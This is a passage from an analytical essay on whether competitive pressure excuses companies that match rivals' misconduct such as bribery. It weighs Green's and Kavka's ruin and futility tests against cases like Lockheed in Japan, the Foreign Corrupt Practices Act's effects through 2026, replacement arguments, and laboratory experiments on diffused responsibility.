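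The five conditions are meant to follow from a picture of moral reasoning in which an impartial person decides whether to approve a public rule that lets companies match their rivals. This person has no stake in any particular company and might turn out to be its customer or its competitor. They would want to know how much the company stands to lose, how much its conduct would hurt others, whether the rule would make wrongdoing more common, and who would suffer if the company refused to match its rivals. Green compares this approach with John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Rawls regarded it as a way of expressing more basic features of moral reasoning. Like Rawls, Green tests his principles against judgments about particular cases.

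### The customs bribe

One of those cases concerns a customs official in a country where importers commonly pay bribes. Green varies the importer and what it stands to lose by refusing to pay, from a multinational that faces a few weeks' delay to a small partnership that would collapse. The table applies his conditions to these two cases and two in between, with illustrative details.

| Who is importing, and what refusing would cost | Is the loss serious and unavoidable? | Would the company's choice influence others? | Verdict |
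|---|---|---|---|
| A multinational's goods arrive a few weeks late | No | Yes, officials and other importers notice what it does | Refuse |
| A multinational loses a season's sales in the country | Serious for the local branch, but not for the company | Yes | Refuse |
| A medium-sized company loses a third of its annual sales | Serious, but perhaps avoidable with a loan or by using another port | A little | Depends on the alternatives |
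| A small partnership loses its only shipment and collapses | Yes | Hardly at all | May pay |

Every row has the same official, bribe and local custom. The verdict changes because the loss from refusing grows while the importer's influence shrinks. A multinational can absorb a delay, and if it pays, officials learn that even the most powerful importers give in. The partners in a two-person firm will lose their business if they refuse, and nobody else will notice their refusal.

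Green also gives prudential reasons for refusing. A company that refuses to pay an official may protect itself from further extortion in that country, while paying could damage its policies and its standing at home. These reasons are strongest for a company that expects to import for years and has a reputation to lose, and much weaker for a partnership that may fail within the month.

So far, paying is at most permissible. Suppose the container holds insulin, and a local hospital will run out on Friday, before any other supply can arrive. Refusing would now harm the patients, and even the multinational might have a duty to pay. It would first have to check that the hospital had no other source, and perhaps call the health minister.

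The partnership's case is less secure than the table suggests. If everyone knew that importers were allowed to pay bribes whenever refusing would ruin them, a greedy official would have a reason to threaten small importers with ruin, perhaps by holding their goods until they were desperate. Green applies the same reasoning to Williams's murderer, and it counts against letting the partnership pay. Green could answer that a bribe is far less serious than a killing and that corrupt officials already squeeze small importers, so the rule would add little to the harm. That seems plausible, but it depends on how officials behave, which may vary from port to port.

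Green thinks a bribe can be permissible. Griffiths and Crisp analyze four incidents of attempted bribery and similarly conclude that, from a "not implausible" ethical perspective, a business leader might be doing the right thing by paying.

### De George's objection

The business ethicist Richard De George challenged Green almost immediately. In *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), he first notes that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral justification. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes in countries where bribery is common. De George also recalls the biblical story in which Abraham asks God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men can be found there. Abraham doesn't argue that the inhabitants are just because they are only doing what everyone else does.

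These examples count against using "everybody does it" as an excuse by itself, which Green doesn't defend either. A child who wants to stay out late because everyone else does faces no serious loss, and the story of Sodom doesn't suggest that decent behavior would have ruined anybody, so both would fail the ruin test. The bribery example is closer to the dispute, but Green would also reject the claim that a company may pay bribes simply because others in the country do.

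If a company may match its rivals' wrongdoing only when refusing would ruin it and do no good, then ruin and futility seem to provide the justification, and it is unclear what the fact that everybody does it adds. The best answer to this objection is that common practice explains why refusing would be ruinous and futile. An importer that refuses to pay a bribe loses nothing to its competitors if none of them pays either. But this answer makes common practice only a piece of evidence, so a company that has shown that everybody does it must still show that refusing would ruin it and do no good.

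Green's reply, *“Everyone's Doing It”— A Reply to Richard DeGeorge*, appeared in the journal's next issue. In it he refers readers to another of his articles, which interprets the first version of Kant's categorical imperative as a metaphor of legislation. Under that version, we should act only on principles that we could will as universal laws. On Green's reading, a person deciding how to act is in the position of a lawmaker. His five conditions give a similar role to a company weighing its conduct as a public rule.

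### Where Kavka and Green disagree

Kavka and Green both start from Hobbes, require a serious threat to the company, and limit the harm it may do to others. Both would reject the defense from the multinational with the delayed goods but take it seriously from the ruined partnership. They differ most over why it matters that some competitors still follow the rule, and over how much weight to give the example a company sets.

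A company might bribe a buyer to win a contract because one rival has offered a bribe, even though another has bid honestly. The honest bidder then loses its chance. Kavka regards this as unfair to that bidder, apart from the money it loses, and would do so even if the bribe stayed secret and nobody copied it. Green can count the loss as harm to others, but none of his five conditions concerns unfairness as such. They therefore give little protection to a large honest bidder that would barely notice losing the contract, whereas Kavka can still object that the briber took advantage of the honest bidder's restraint.

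Now suppose every bidder pays bribes. The company has no honest rivals left to treat unfairly, and the restraint Kavka wants to protect has already broken down in this market. If bystanders suffer little, his remaining restrictions depend mainly on what the company and its people would lose. Green would still ask what would happen if companies could openly defend paying bribes wherever everyone else pays. Bidders in cleaner markets might start looking for signs that their rivals were cheating, and officials there might start asking for money. Kavka's warning about imitation covers some of this, particularly for prominent companies. But he is concerned with imitation that is likely to happen, while Green also counts the effects a practice would have if it became public.

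The strength of these effects is an empirical question, and it is easy to exaggerate. Hughes doubts that breaking one kind of law makes people less willing to obey others. He points out that people who despise the laws against jaywalking or underage drinking often respect property and tax laws. Rivals that face the same temptation seem most likely to follow a company's bad example, so both philosophers' concerns about imitation are more convincing within an industry than across society.

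Hughes also identifies a problem for any theory based on fairness. When some companies obey a burdensome law and others don't, an honest company must either suffer unfairness by obeying while others cheat, or add to it by taking advantage of those who obey. Hughes argues that theories of fair play don't make clear which is worse, and that when obeying could destroy the company, the unfairness it would suffer is arguably greater than the unfairness it would add. Kavka tells a company to weigh its own interests against the unfairness to companies that obey, but without a scale for doing so, two conscientious managers could reach opposite conclusions.

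Hughes thinks no weighing is needed for some laws. He starts from the Kantian idea that you shouldn't act on a way of reasoning if endorsing it in others would be inconsistent with your own purposes. Every company relies on rights to money, land and goods, and he holds that those rights mostly exist because the law creates them. He concludes that companies must obey the laws that directly define such rights, even if their competitors don't and the business fails as a result. He accepts that fairness or self-preservation may justify violating other kinds of law.

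Hughes's view is stricter than Kavka's or Green's. Consider a shop whose rivals hide their cash income from the tax authorities and undercut its prices. Kavka and Green might permit the shop to cheat if it couldn't survive otherwise. If the tax is one of the laws that define who is entitled to what, Hughes would say that the shop has to pay it, even if that forces it to close.

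## Would refusing really ruin the company?

Hughes says the shop should pay its tax, even though it would close if it did. Most companies that plead competitive pressure are in less danger, though the plea often sounds the same. "We couldn't have competed" might mean that the company would have earned less, lost customers, lost its influence over the industry, or gone out of business. Kavka and Green both require a serious threat, so a company has to show which of these losses it faced.

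### Degrees of loss

Suppose a company sells 100,000 pumps a year and makes $10 on each after paying for labor and materials. Its fixed costs, such as rent and loan repayments, come to $800,000 a year, which leaves a profit of $200,000. It also has $500,000 in the bank. Its rivals then start bribing the engineers who choose pumps for their employers, and the company refuses to do the same.

| Sales lost by refusing | Annual result | How long the company can last |
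|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 profit | Indefinitely |
| 10% | $100,000 profit | Indefinitely |
| 20% | Breaks even | Indefinitely, if nothing else goes wrong |
| 30% | $100,000 loss | Five years |
| 60% | $400,000 loss | Fifteen months |

A company can truthfully say it lost market share by being honest whether it lost 10 percent of its sales or 60 percent, but only the larger loss brings it close to ruin. Even a company that loses 30 percent has five years to find new customers or a cheaper building. To judge a company's claim that refusing would have ruined it, we need to know how much business it expected to lose, how thin its margins were and how long its money would have lasted.

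Small losses can grow. A company that sells fewer pumps may pay more for parts, raise its prices and lose more customers, so a manager may sincerely fear that a 10 percent loss this year will eventually become 60 percent. That fear deserves some weight if other honest companies in the industry have declined this way.

Lost influence is harder to assess because it doesn't appear in the accounts. A company may say that officials and standards committees will stop listening to it if it falls behind, and AI developers have a similar fear. But losing influence hurts a company's owners or employees only if they also lose money or jobs as a result. Otherwise, how much the loss matters depends on what the company would have done with the influence. This plea is therefore a version of the replacement argument, and it is also nearly impossible to disprove.

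### Whose ruin?

Even the collapse of a company isn't always a moral disaster. Suppose a company has no employees and exists only to hold a patent. If its two owners dissolve it and keep the patent themselves, nobody is worse off. When a factory goes bankrupt and a competitor buys it, keeping all 300 workers on the same pay, the shareholders lose their investment, but the workers may notice little change. But if the only large employer in a remote town closes for good, hundreds of families may be in serious trouble.

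In each case a company ended, but the cases differ morally because of what happened to the people who depended on it. This is why Kavka treats a company's right to defend itself as derived from the rights of its owners and employees. A company that claims refusing would ruin it should therefore be able to say who would suffer and how badly.

In *Must bribery always be unethical?*, Griffiths and Crisp describe four improper demands that Griffiths faced while running Latin American operations for international consulting firms. In three of them, someone on the client's side wanted money before releasing a contract that the firm had fairly won or was about to win. Each contract would have employed ten to twenty consultants, many with young families, whom Griffiths would otherwise have had to let go when jobs were scarce. They think these consequences weigh heavily in favor of paying, although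 they also count the danger of inviting more demands and the risk of prison against it.

Losing a job in a bad market is a serious harm, but none of the three firms was about to collapse. In one case, Griffiths's unit was well behind its annual sales target. In another, Griffiths badly needed a first paying client for a new environmental service. A rival that won the work would also have needed consultants and might have hired some of the same people.

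Size matters for a similar reason. A $10 million contract is 0.1 percent of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but most of annual sales for one that sells $12 million. Diversification matters too, since a large company that sells one product to one government may be more fragile than a medium-sized company with customers in thirty countries.

A diversified company can make itself look fragile by describing only the branch that is in trouble. In the remaining case that Griffiths and Crisp describe, a government minister telephoned the local office of a global firm and warned that if it bid for a project at a state pension agency, it would get no more government work while that administration lasted. State-owned companies supplied over 95 percent of the firm's revenue in that market, so the local office faced near ruin. The firm as a whole faced the loss of only one market,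 and it could presumably have covered the office's losses for a while or moved some of the staff. Employees who couldn't move abroad might still have lost their jobs, so a company's size weakens the claim of ruin but doesn't always defeat it.

### What makes a loss unavoidable?

The firm decided that the minister was bluffing and submitted its bid anyway. It lost the contract, but Griffiths and Crisp don't report that the minister carried out the threat. In another of their cases, the other company in a joint venture asked Griffiths's firm to share the cost of a 3 percent "contribution" to an election campaign. Griffiths refused, because the firm would have thrown out any partner caught doing this. The venture still won the contract, and Griffiths never asked whether the other company had paid.

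Griffiths and Crisp say that the only choice in all four cases was to accept or decline. But in at least one case, declining turned out to be less damaging than it first appeared, though perhaps only because somebody else paid the bribe. A manager who treats every threat as certain will overestimate the damage from refusing.

Hughes's list of alternatives, which includes suing the rival and lobbying for enforcement, raises the question of how many unlikely options a company has to try. Suppose a company has three options, each with a one-in-three chance of saving it. Each will probably fail, but if their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three fail is two-thirds cubed, or about 30 percent. The company then has about a 70 percent chance of surviving without breaking the rule, so it can't call its ruin unavoidable just because no single option is likely to work.

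An alternative to breaking the rule doesn't have to be painless. If a loan would keep the company open but wipe out its dividends for three years, refusing would cost three years of dividends rather than ruin the company. Moral philosophers are still more lenient here than criminal courts, which generally reserve the defense of duress for threats of death or serious injury. But a company needs to have looked for alternatives before it broke the rule, since it is easy to decide afterwards that none would have worked.

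### Lockheed in Japan

Kavka's main real-world example is Lockheed, the American aircraft manufacturer. In the early 1970s, while Lockheed was trying to sell its TriStar passenger jet to a Japanese airline, its president, A. Carl Kotchian, authorized secret payments to senior Japanese officials. The most notorious was 500 million yen for the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. Longreads' *The Second Half of Watergate Was Bigger, Worse, and Forgotten* (2018) puts Lockheed's payments of this kind worldwide at $200 million, and says another aerospace company, Northrop, paid foreign agents $30 million in two years.

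Kotchian later defended the payments in print, noting that they had not been illegal under American law at the time and that Lockheed's competitors accepted the same system. If Lockheed wanted its plane to have a chance, he wrote, "we had to follow the functioning system." He also implied that a competitor would have paid if Lockheed had refused. Lockheed had already suffered several setbacks abroad, and its workers and stockholders needed the sale.

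Much of this defense is about winning a sale rather than keeping the company alive. The remark about workers and stockholders comes closest to claiming that refusing would have ruined Lockheed, and it is somewhat persuasive. Lockheed was large but in trouble, and in 1971 Congress had guaranteed $250 million in loans to keep it going. But the guarantee also shows that Lockheed had been able to find help elsewhere. Kotchian still needed to show that losing the Japanese order would have ruined the company, and that only bribery could have prevented it.

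Kavka has doubts about the second point. When the bribes became public, some high Japanese officials lost their positions. Kavka suggests that Lockheed might have achieved something similar by refusing to pay and promptly revealing what the officials had asked for. So Kotchian had a third option besides paying and quietly losing the order. Going public might not have sold any planes, and Kotchian could not have known how the Japanese public would react. He also had nobody obvious to complain to, since, as Kavka notes, the government condoned or encouraged the misconduct. Still, exposing the officials might have made it harder for a competitor to win the order with a bribe. Kavka leaves open whether the scandal did much to reduce bribery in Japan.

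### The honest tax return

Lockheed feared losing business to a competitor, but in the Italian tax case a company could suffer for its honesty even if no competitor took anything from it. Kavka takes the case from Arthur Kelly, an American steel executive, who wrote that Italian companies understated their profits by 30 to 70 percent. The tax authorities expected this and treated each return as an opening bid.

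Suppose two banks each earn 100 million lire, and the tax authorities assume every company reports half its profits. The first bank reports 50 million, and after some bargaining, it and the authorities agree on 100 million. The second bank reports the true figure, so the authorities suspect it earned 200 million, and the two sides settle on 150 million. The honest bank owes tax on 50 million lire it didn't earn.

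Something like this happened to Kavka's honest bank manager, who ran the Italian subsidiary of an American bank. Kavka seems right that the manager could justifiably have understated the profits, but ruin can't be the reason, because an American bank can presumably survive a large tax bill in Italy. A better reason is that a false return would have misled nobody. The officials knew how to read one, and if the bargaining worked well, they collected roughly what the law required. An honest return informed them no better, because they refused to believe it.

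The case therefore resembles the Roman bus stop more than the widget maker's bribe. It suggests that a company may sometimes follow a bad convention just to avoid unfair treatment, if doing so deceives nobody and does the public little harm. It doesn't show that the prospect of lower profit justifies bribery. Even in Italy, the bank should first have found out whether the officials would accept an independent audit, which might have let it tell the truth without paying extra.

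### The 1977 ban as a test

Nobody knows what would have happened to Lockheed if Kotchian had refused to pay. But scandals like Lockheed's led Congress to pass the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which barred American companies from bribing foreign officials while many of their foreign rivals could go on paying. When President Carter signed the law, he called bribery "ethically repugnant and competitively unnecessary." American companies should have lost a lot of business in countries where bribery was common if Kotchian was right, and little if Carter was right about competition.

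Primoff wrote in *Implications for the Practitioner* that many companies had lost valuable contracts, pulled out of joint ventures or failed to find effective sales agents. But Primoff blamed the lost contracts on the time it took to check agents and set up safeguards, and the abandoned ventures on fear of liability for what foreign partners might do. These problems came from complying with an unclear law, and they don't show that a competitor won by paying a bribe.

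Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, used trade figures to compare the American market share in countries where the law was reportedly an important obstacle to trade with that in other countries. He found no difference between the two groups and concluded that the law had not hurt American exports.

The comparison between countries matters because a company can easily blame the ban on bribery for a decline that has other causes. Suppose the American share falls from 20 to 15 percent in countries where bribery is common. If it also falls from 20 to 15 percent elsewhere, the ban probably isn't responsible. If it falls only to 18 percent elsewhere, the ban might explain the extra three points lost where bribery is common.

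*The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's Consequences for U.S. Trade*, which combines trade data with interviews at foreign firms in Nigeria, also found no evidence that enforcement had slowed the growth of American trade. Trade with countries that had a reputation for bribery had grown faster than trade with other countries.

By contrast, the economist James Hines found in *Forbidden Payment* (1995) that American business activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977, based on four indicators that included direct investment and aircraft exports. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without making bribery much less important in international business.

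These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Graham measured shares of trade, while Hines looked at a wider range of activity. A company afraid of bribery charges might keep shipping machines to a local distributor but decide against building a factory, which needs permits from a dozen officials. Exports would then stay steady while investment fell. Graham also published only seven years after the law passed, so he could not have seen its slower effects.

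Weak enforcement makes the early results hard to interpret. Brewster's *Enforcing the FCPA* shows that the government deliberately enforced the law lightly for its first two decades, while it pressed other countries to adopt similar rules. The early results show how much companies lost by refusing to pay bribes only if companies actually refused. Graham's result could mean that honest companies lost little, or that many companies quietly kept paying bribes. The drop that Hines found suggests that at least some companies changed their behavior.

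The ban may also have helped some companies. Davis, a law professor at New York University, sets out the argument that bribery is an expensive way to win favors, so banning it may push companies towards cheaper and more legitimate methods. The ban also gives salespeople a good reason to offer when they refuse to pay an official, because they can truthfully say, "I would go to prison." Rose-Ackerman and Hunt think the debate has focused too much on contracts lost to corrupt competitors, and they note that there are no hard statistics on the overall costs and benefits.

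Hines's result is the best evidence for Kotchian's side, but it shows lost business rather than ruin. A company that gives up on a factory in one country can often build it in another. A small exporter that depended on a single corrupt market could have gone under without visibly changing the national figures, so those figures can't show whether every company survived. They are still evidence against the general claim that American companies could not survive abroad without paying bribes.

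After 1977, American companies also pressed Washington to get foreign competitors placed under the same restrictions. They eventually succeeded when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an anti-bribery convention in 1997. According to Brewster, the United States stepped up enforcement only after that. Companies can avoid a competitive disadvantage by getting their rivals bound too, but this took twenty years, which is far too long for a company that will run out of money in fifteen months.

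### The 2025 pause

President Trump revived the complaint about unfair competition in February 2025, when he signed *Executive Order 14209* (2025). The order required the attorney general to review existing cases under the Act and, with individual exceptions, to open no new ones for 180 days. Trump argued that prosecutors were punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations." He said this harmed American competitiveness and therefore national security, which he said depends partly on American companies "gaining strategic business advantages" in areas such as critical minerals and deep-water ports.

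Here a government makes the "everybody does it" defense on behalf of its companies, but the defense falls far short of the ruin test. The order contains no estimate of lost contracts or jobs and no example of a company that the law had driven out of business. Kavka's offensive violator also seeks an advantage. The reference to routine practices does suggest that rivals are already paying, but this would at most show that American companies were at a disadvantage, and the order doesn't state how large it was.

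The pause ended after four months, on June 9, 2025, when the deputy attorney general issued the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). The guidelines direct prosecutors to focus on bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or deprives identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, rather than on routine practices and small courtesies. Prosecutors must also consider how an investigation would affect a company's employees, which is close to Kavka's reason for caring about corporate survival.

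The guidelines undercut part of the argument for the pause. They state that bribery puts law-abiding companies, including American ones, at a serious disadvantage, and that the largest cases under the Act have overwhelmingly been against foreign companies. When the law passed in 1977, it applied to Americans but not to many of their rivals. By 2025, American prosecutors could also pursue many of those rivals, so weaker enforcement could expose an honest American exporter to more bribery by its competitors, including other American companies.

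Enforcement did fall sharply. According to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026), the Justice Department averaged more than 40 actions a year between 2017 and 2020, and the SEC 14. In 2025, the Justice Department brought seven, only two of them against companies, and the SEC brought none. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the SEC had still brought no new actions under the Act by mid-July 2026.

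The retreat has helped foreign defendants as well as American companies. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged $265 million bribery scheme, arguing that India was better placed to handle it. American companies can still be prosecuted, however. In July, the Scoular Company, an agricultural business in Nebraska, accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement for violating the Act's ban on bribery. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) records two more guilty pleas by individuals that month. An exporter in late 2026 still can't legally pay the minister, though it is less likely to be prosecuted if it does.

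The company may also have a new alternative to paying. On November 16, 2026, the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which targets foreign officials who demand bribes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). Kavka's widget maker had no legal means of stopping its competitors from paying, but an American company in that position today could at least report the official who asked. One case is too few to show that reporting works. WilmerHale also warns that such investigations may bring closer scrutiny of companies' own dealings with officials, which will worry companies that have paid bribes before more than those that haven't.

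## Does it matter that refusing would change nothing?

Refusing to match their competitors' conduct would ruin some companies. Even then, we might expect a company to refuse if doing so protected enough other people. Companies usually answer that their sacrifice would protect nobody. Gleeson said that AIB's borrowers would have gone to other banks, and Kotchian implied that a competitor would have paid the Japanese officials if Lockheed had not.

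### Pointless sacrifice

The simplest defense of this answer is Kurt Baier's argument about pointless sacrifice, which Green draws on. It concerns conduct that does harm only when many people engage in it. For example, one person who cuts across a lawn leaves no mark, but a hundred people wear a path. If the other ninety-nine will cut across anyway, the grass will die even if you walk around it, so on Baier's reasoning you have no reason to do so.

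This seems right about the lawn, but it is less clear how far it applies to companies, because a company can often do harm alone. One bribe can send a hospital contract to the wrong builder, and one tanker of solvent can kill the fish in a stream. Baier's reasoning covers such cases only if somebody else would do the same harm in the company's place.

Baier also made a large exception, which Green quotes in the notes to *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*. Leaving immediate consequences aside, he thought people must refrain if "the morality or the custom or the law of the group" already forbids the conduct. His argument therefore does little to excuse an American exporter that paid bribes after 1977, even if refusing would have changed nothing. Green objects that Baier doesn't discuss conduct that no rule forbids yet but that people would find unacceptable if companies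 did it openly. This omission matters most in new industries, where companies often act before rules exist.

### Three claims that sound alike

A company that says refusing "would make no difference" may mean that its rivals won't stop, that the total harm will stay the same, or that the total harm will rise because worse companies will take its place. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose a paint company dumps 100 barrels of solvent in a river each year, and its rivals together dump 900. The company is considering paying for proper disposal, which would raise its prices.

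| What happens if the company stops dumping | Barrels in the river each year |
|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before and gain no customers | 900 |
| Rivals gain half the company's customers | 950 |
| Rivals gain all its customers | 1,000 |
| Rivals gain all its customers and dump twice as much for each extra can of paint | 1,100 |

In every row, the company can truthfully say that its rivals will not stop. But in the top two rows, stopping keeps 100 or 50 barrels out of the river, so the sacrifice isn't pointless.

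A company can therefore pass the futility test, at least in the sense that no rival would reform, even though its own refusal would do some good. Baier's argument depends on the stronger claim that refusing would leave the total harm unchanged. Green's condition about serious harm to others, which can turn permission to match rivals' conduct into a duty, depends on the claim that refusing would increase the harm.

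A company's claim that refusing would not change the total amount of wrongdoing is usually strongest when there is a single prize. If a minister will award a contract to whoever pays a bribe, and two bidders are ready to pay, an honest third bidder changes only who wins. In most markets, though, rivals need spare capacity to take on a competitor's customers. If AIB had stopped lending, other Irish banks would have had to find the money for its borrowers. They might have charged more or turned away the riskiest developers, in which case AIB's restraint would have reduced reckless lending a little, even if most of its customers found another bank within a week.

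### Harms too small to notice

A company might concede that it adds to the harm but say that it adds too little to matter. Jonathan Glover answered this in a 1975 article, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes all of one villager's beans. The next week, the bandits feel bad, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody. But the bandits eat as much as before, and the villagers go just as hungry.

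Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act should count as causing a hundredth of it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), class notes on his article, distinguishes thresholds of this kind, where people cannot detect a small change, from absolute thresholds, where nothing happens until the total passes some limit. For example, the fish in a river might survive 950 barrels of solvent but die at 951.

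Kagan (2011) discusses cases where many people acting together produce a bad result, although no single act seems to matter. In one example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens only after selling 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but one in 25 does, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the butcher's orders. Similarly, a paint company that doesn't know how much pollution the river can take before its fish die can't treat its own barrels as harmless, because they may be the ones that kill the fish.

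These replies work against the excuse that a contribution is small, but not against the excuse that somebody else would make it instead. Suppose another bandit is hiding behind a tree, ready to take any bean you leave. You would still be stealing a hundredth of the village's lunch, but the villagers would have no more to eat if you refused.

Glover answered that version by pointing to less direct effects. People who act against their own ideals add to the "amoral climate" that Green discussed, and they may also suffer psychologically. A loan officer who approves bad loans because other banks would approve them teaches a trainee that this is how banking works. The officer may also find the next bad loan easier to approve.

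A bribe that a hardened executive pays in secret may have neither effect, but Green's publicity test covers this case. Class notes from Pomona College describe a related worry in Glover's article, that people would use specious claims about making no difference to rationalize terrible behavior. One solution in the notes is to keep the reasoning secret from most people, but a company that defends itself in public can hardly rely on that.

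### Does it matter who does the harm?

Glover's article, which a Polish journal republished as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will do it if he or she refuses. Many people find this replacement argument repellent even when its factual claim is true.

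Bernard Williams had described a similar case two years earlier. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. If only results count, George should apparently take the job, and may even do some good by working slowly. Williams thought it also mattered that George would be giving up commitments his life is built around. A safety researcher deciding whether to leave an AI company can face much the same choice.

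Glover named a principle of this kind after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world but not through him. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader who asked whether "someone else would" is a credible defense, says that Kantians and virtue theorists are the most likely to care who does the harm. But he notes that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, may care too, because someone who injures a person on the grounds that the injury was coming anyway may have a weak character and go on to commit worse injustices.

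The usual criticism of Williams's view is that it puts a person's moral purity ahead of other people's safety. If George could delay a terrible weapon by five years by taking the job, refusing it would show little concern for the weapon's victims. The criticism is much weaker when the harm would be the same whether or not he took the job, because taking it would then help only his own family.

It is also unclear whether a company has the kind of integrity Williams had in mind. Its employees do, and they are the ones who have to deliver the bribe to the minister. A company can avoid the puzzle by asking what its victims could complain about. Suppose ten companies are each willing to bribe an official to approve an unsafe bridge, one does, and the bridge falls. That company can say that the other nine would have paid. But any of the others could have said the same if it had paid the bribe,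 so if this were enough to justify bribery, the bridge could fall without anyone having done wrong. The injured drivers would reasonably reject that conclusion.

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses, seems to have reached a similar view. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it." He compared the argument to saying that murder is fine if someone else would have committed it.

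### The most responsible brewer

The replacement argument is harder to dismiss when the replacement would be worse. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used this version in 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He replied that other Western countries would quickly fill the gap, "with nothing like the same compunctions".

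Green considers a business version in which a company that markets beer claims to be the most responsible seller. It argues that if it held back, less responsible sellers would win its customers and do more damage. Green accepts that a company may be justified in doing a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, but he requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the greater harm would otherwise follow.

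Even a brewer that really is the most responsible might fail to prove that withdrawing would make things worse. Suppose it sponsors student parties that lead to 100 injuries a year, and its rivals' parties would lead to 150 among the same number of students. If the brewer withdraws and rivals take over 80 percent of its parties, there will be 120 injuries, which is more than if it had stayed. If they take over only half, there will be 75. The brewer therefore has to know how many parties its rivals would take over as well as how badly they would run them.

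The brewer also has to consider more than whether to stay in the market or leave. It could keep selling beer in shops and stop sponsoring student parties, or keep the parties and limit the free drinks. Being the most responsible seller might justify its presence in the market, but would not by itself justify copying its rivals' worst promotions. The more it copies them, the less difference it makes to the students which brewer runs the party.

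The demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt may seem excessive. Suppose the brewer thinks that if it withdrew, there would be an 80 percent chance that rivals would take over most of its parties, causing 20 extra injuries, and a 20 percent chance that they would take over only half, preventing 25. By that estimate, withdrawing would cause an average of 11 extra injuries (80 percent of 20, minus 20 percent of 25). Someone who cares only about results would tell the brewer to stay, even though the brewer is far from certain that withdrawing would do harm.

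The 80 percent is the brewer's own estimate, and the brewer makes money by staying. If brewers who feel this sure are right only half the time, withdrawing would prevent an average of 2.5 injuries, and the advice should be reversed. There is good reason to suspect such overconfidence, because executives in the surveys by Baumhart and others consistently rated their own ethics above their peers'. All ten brewers in a market could sincerely believe they were the most responsible, but unless there was a tie, only one could be right.

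Green also worries that if people accepted the argument too easily, any company could defend a harmful practice by pointing to a worse competitor, and the practice would spread among companies that each claimed to be holding back something worse. Criminal courts use the same standard of proof because they would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one. Green's standard similarly protects the people a company would harm, although it will sometimes require a company to withdraw when it should have stayed.

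That price could be high, and a company may find it nearly impossible to prove beyond reasonable doubt what its competitors would do. Still, some companies could come close. If another brewer had recently stopped sponsoring parties in a neighboring city, hospital records might show whether injuries rose. The insulin importer in the earlier customs example could get even stronger evidence by calling the hospital. A weaker standard might be reasonable when the harm from staying is small and easy to reverse, but Green's seems about right for deaths or permanent injuries.

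### What people do when they can be replaced

Green's concern that the argument would spread harmful practices is partly a prediction about behavior, and experimenters have tested something close to it. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech gave 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a real choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them as surplus, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

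When participants decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money and let a mouse die. Other participants decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of a group's mice would die if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6 percent of participants took it. The people who thought it least likely that everyone else would refuse were the most likely to take the money, which is consistent with the replacement argument.

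Every mouse in the group condition died, largely because one person taking the money was enough to kill all of a group's mice. If each of the eight members had been as likely to take the money as people deciding alone, at 46 percent, the chance that all eight would refuse was under 1 percent. That rate may be too high for the groups, though, because people deciding alone were deciding the fate of only one mouse. From participants' choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9 percent would take €10 if they alone were deciding the fate of eight mice. On that estimate, nearly half of the groups would have saved their mice if everyone had acted as though the decision were theirs alone, so the belief that somebody else would take the money was largely self-fulfilling.

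A second experiment, with 481 participants, replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled a joint donation of €120, 58.3 percent kept the money, and the share rose by 12.5 percentage points when the groups played again. When group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, 72.1 percent kept the money. Of the 153 people who knew that someone had already canceled the donation, eight still gave up their €10. Baier would presumably have said that the other 145 did nothing wrong, since refusing the money could not have restored the donation.

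Markets also involve prices and repeated deals. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade canceled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. In one version, each trader could make only one trade, so a trader who held back reduced the total number of trades. In another, each could make up to three. In the last, each could make as many trades as the whole market could support, so the others could replace anyone who held back.

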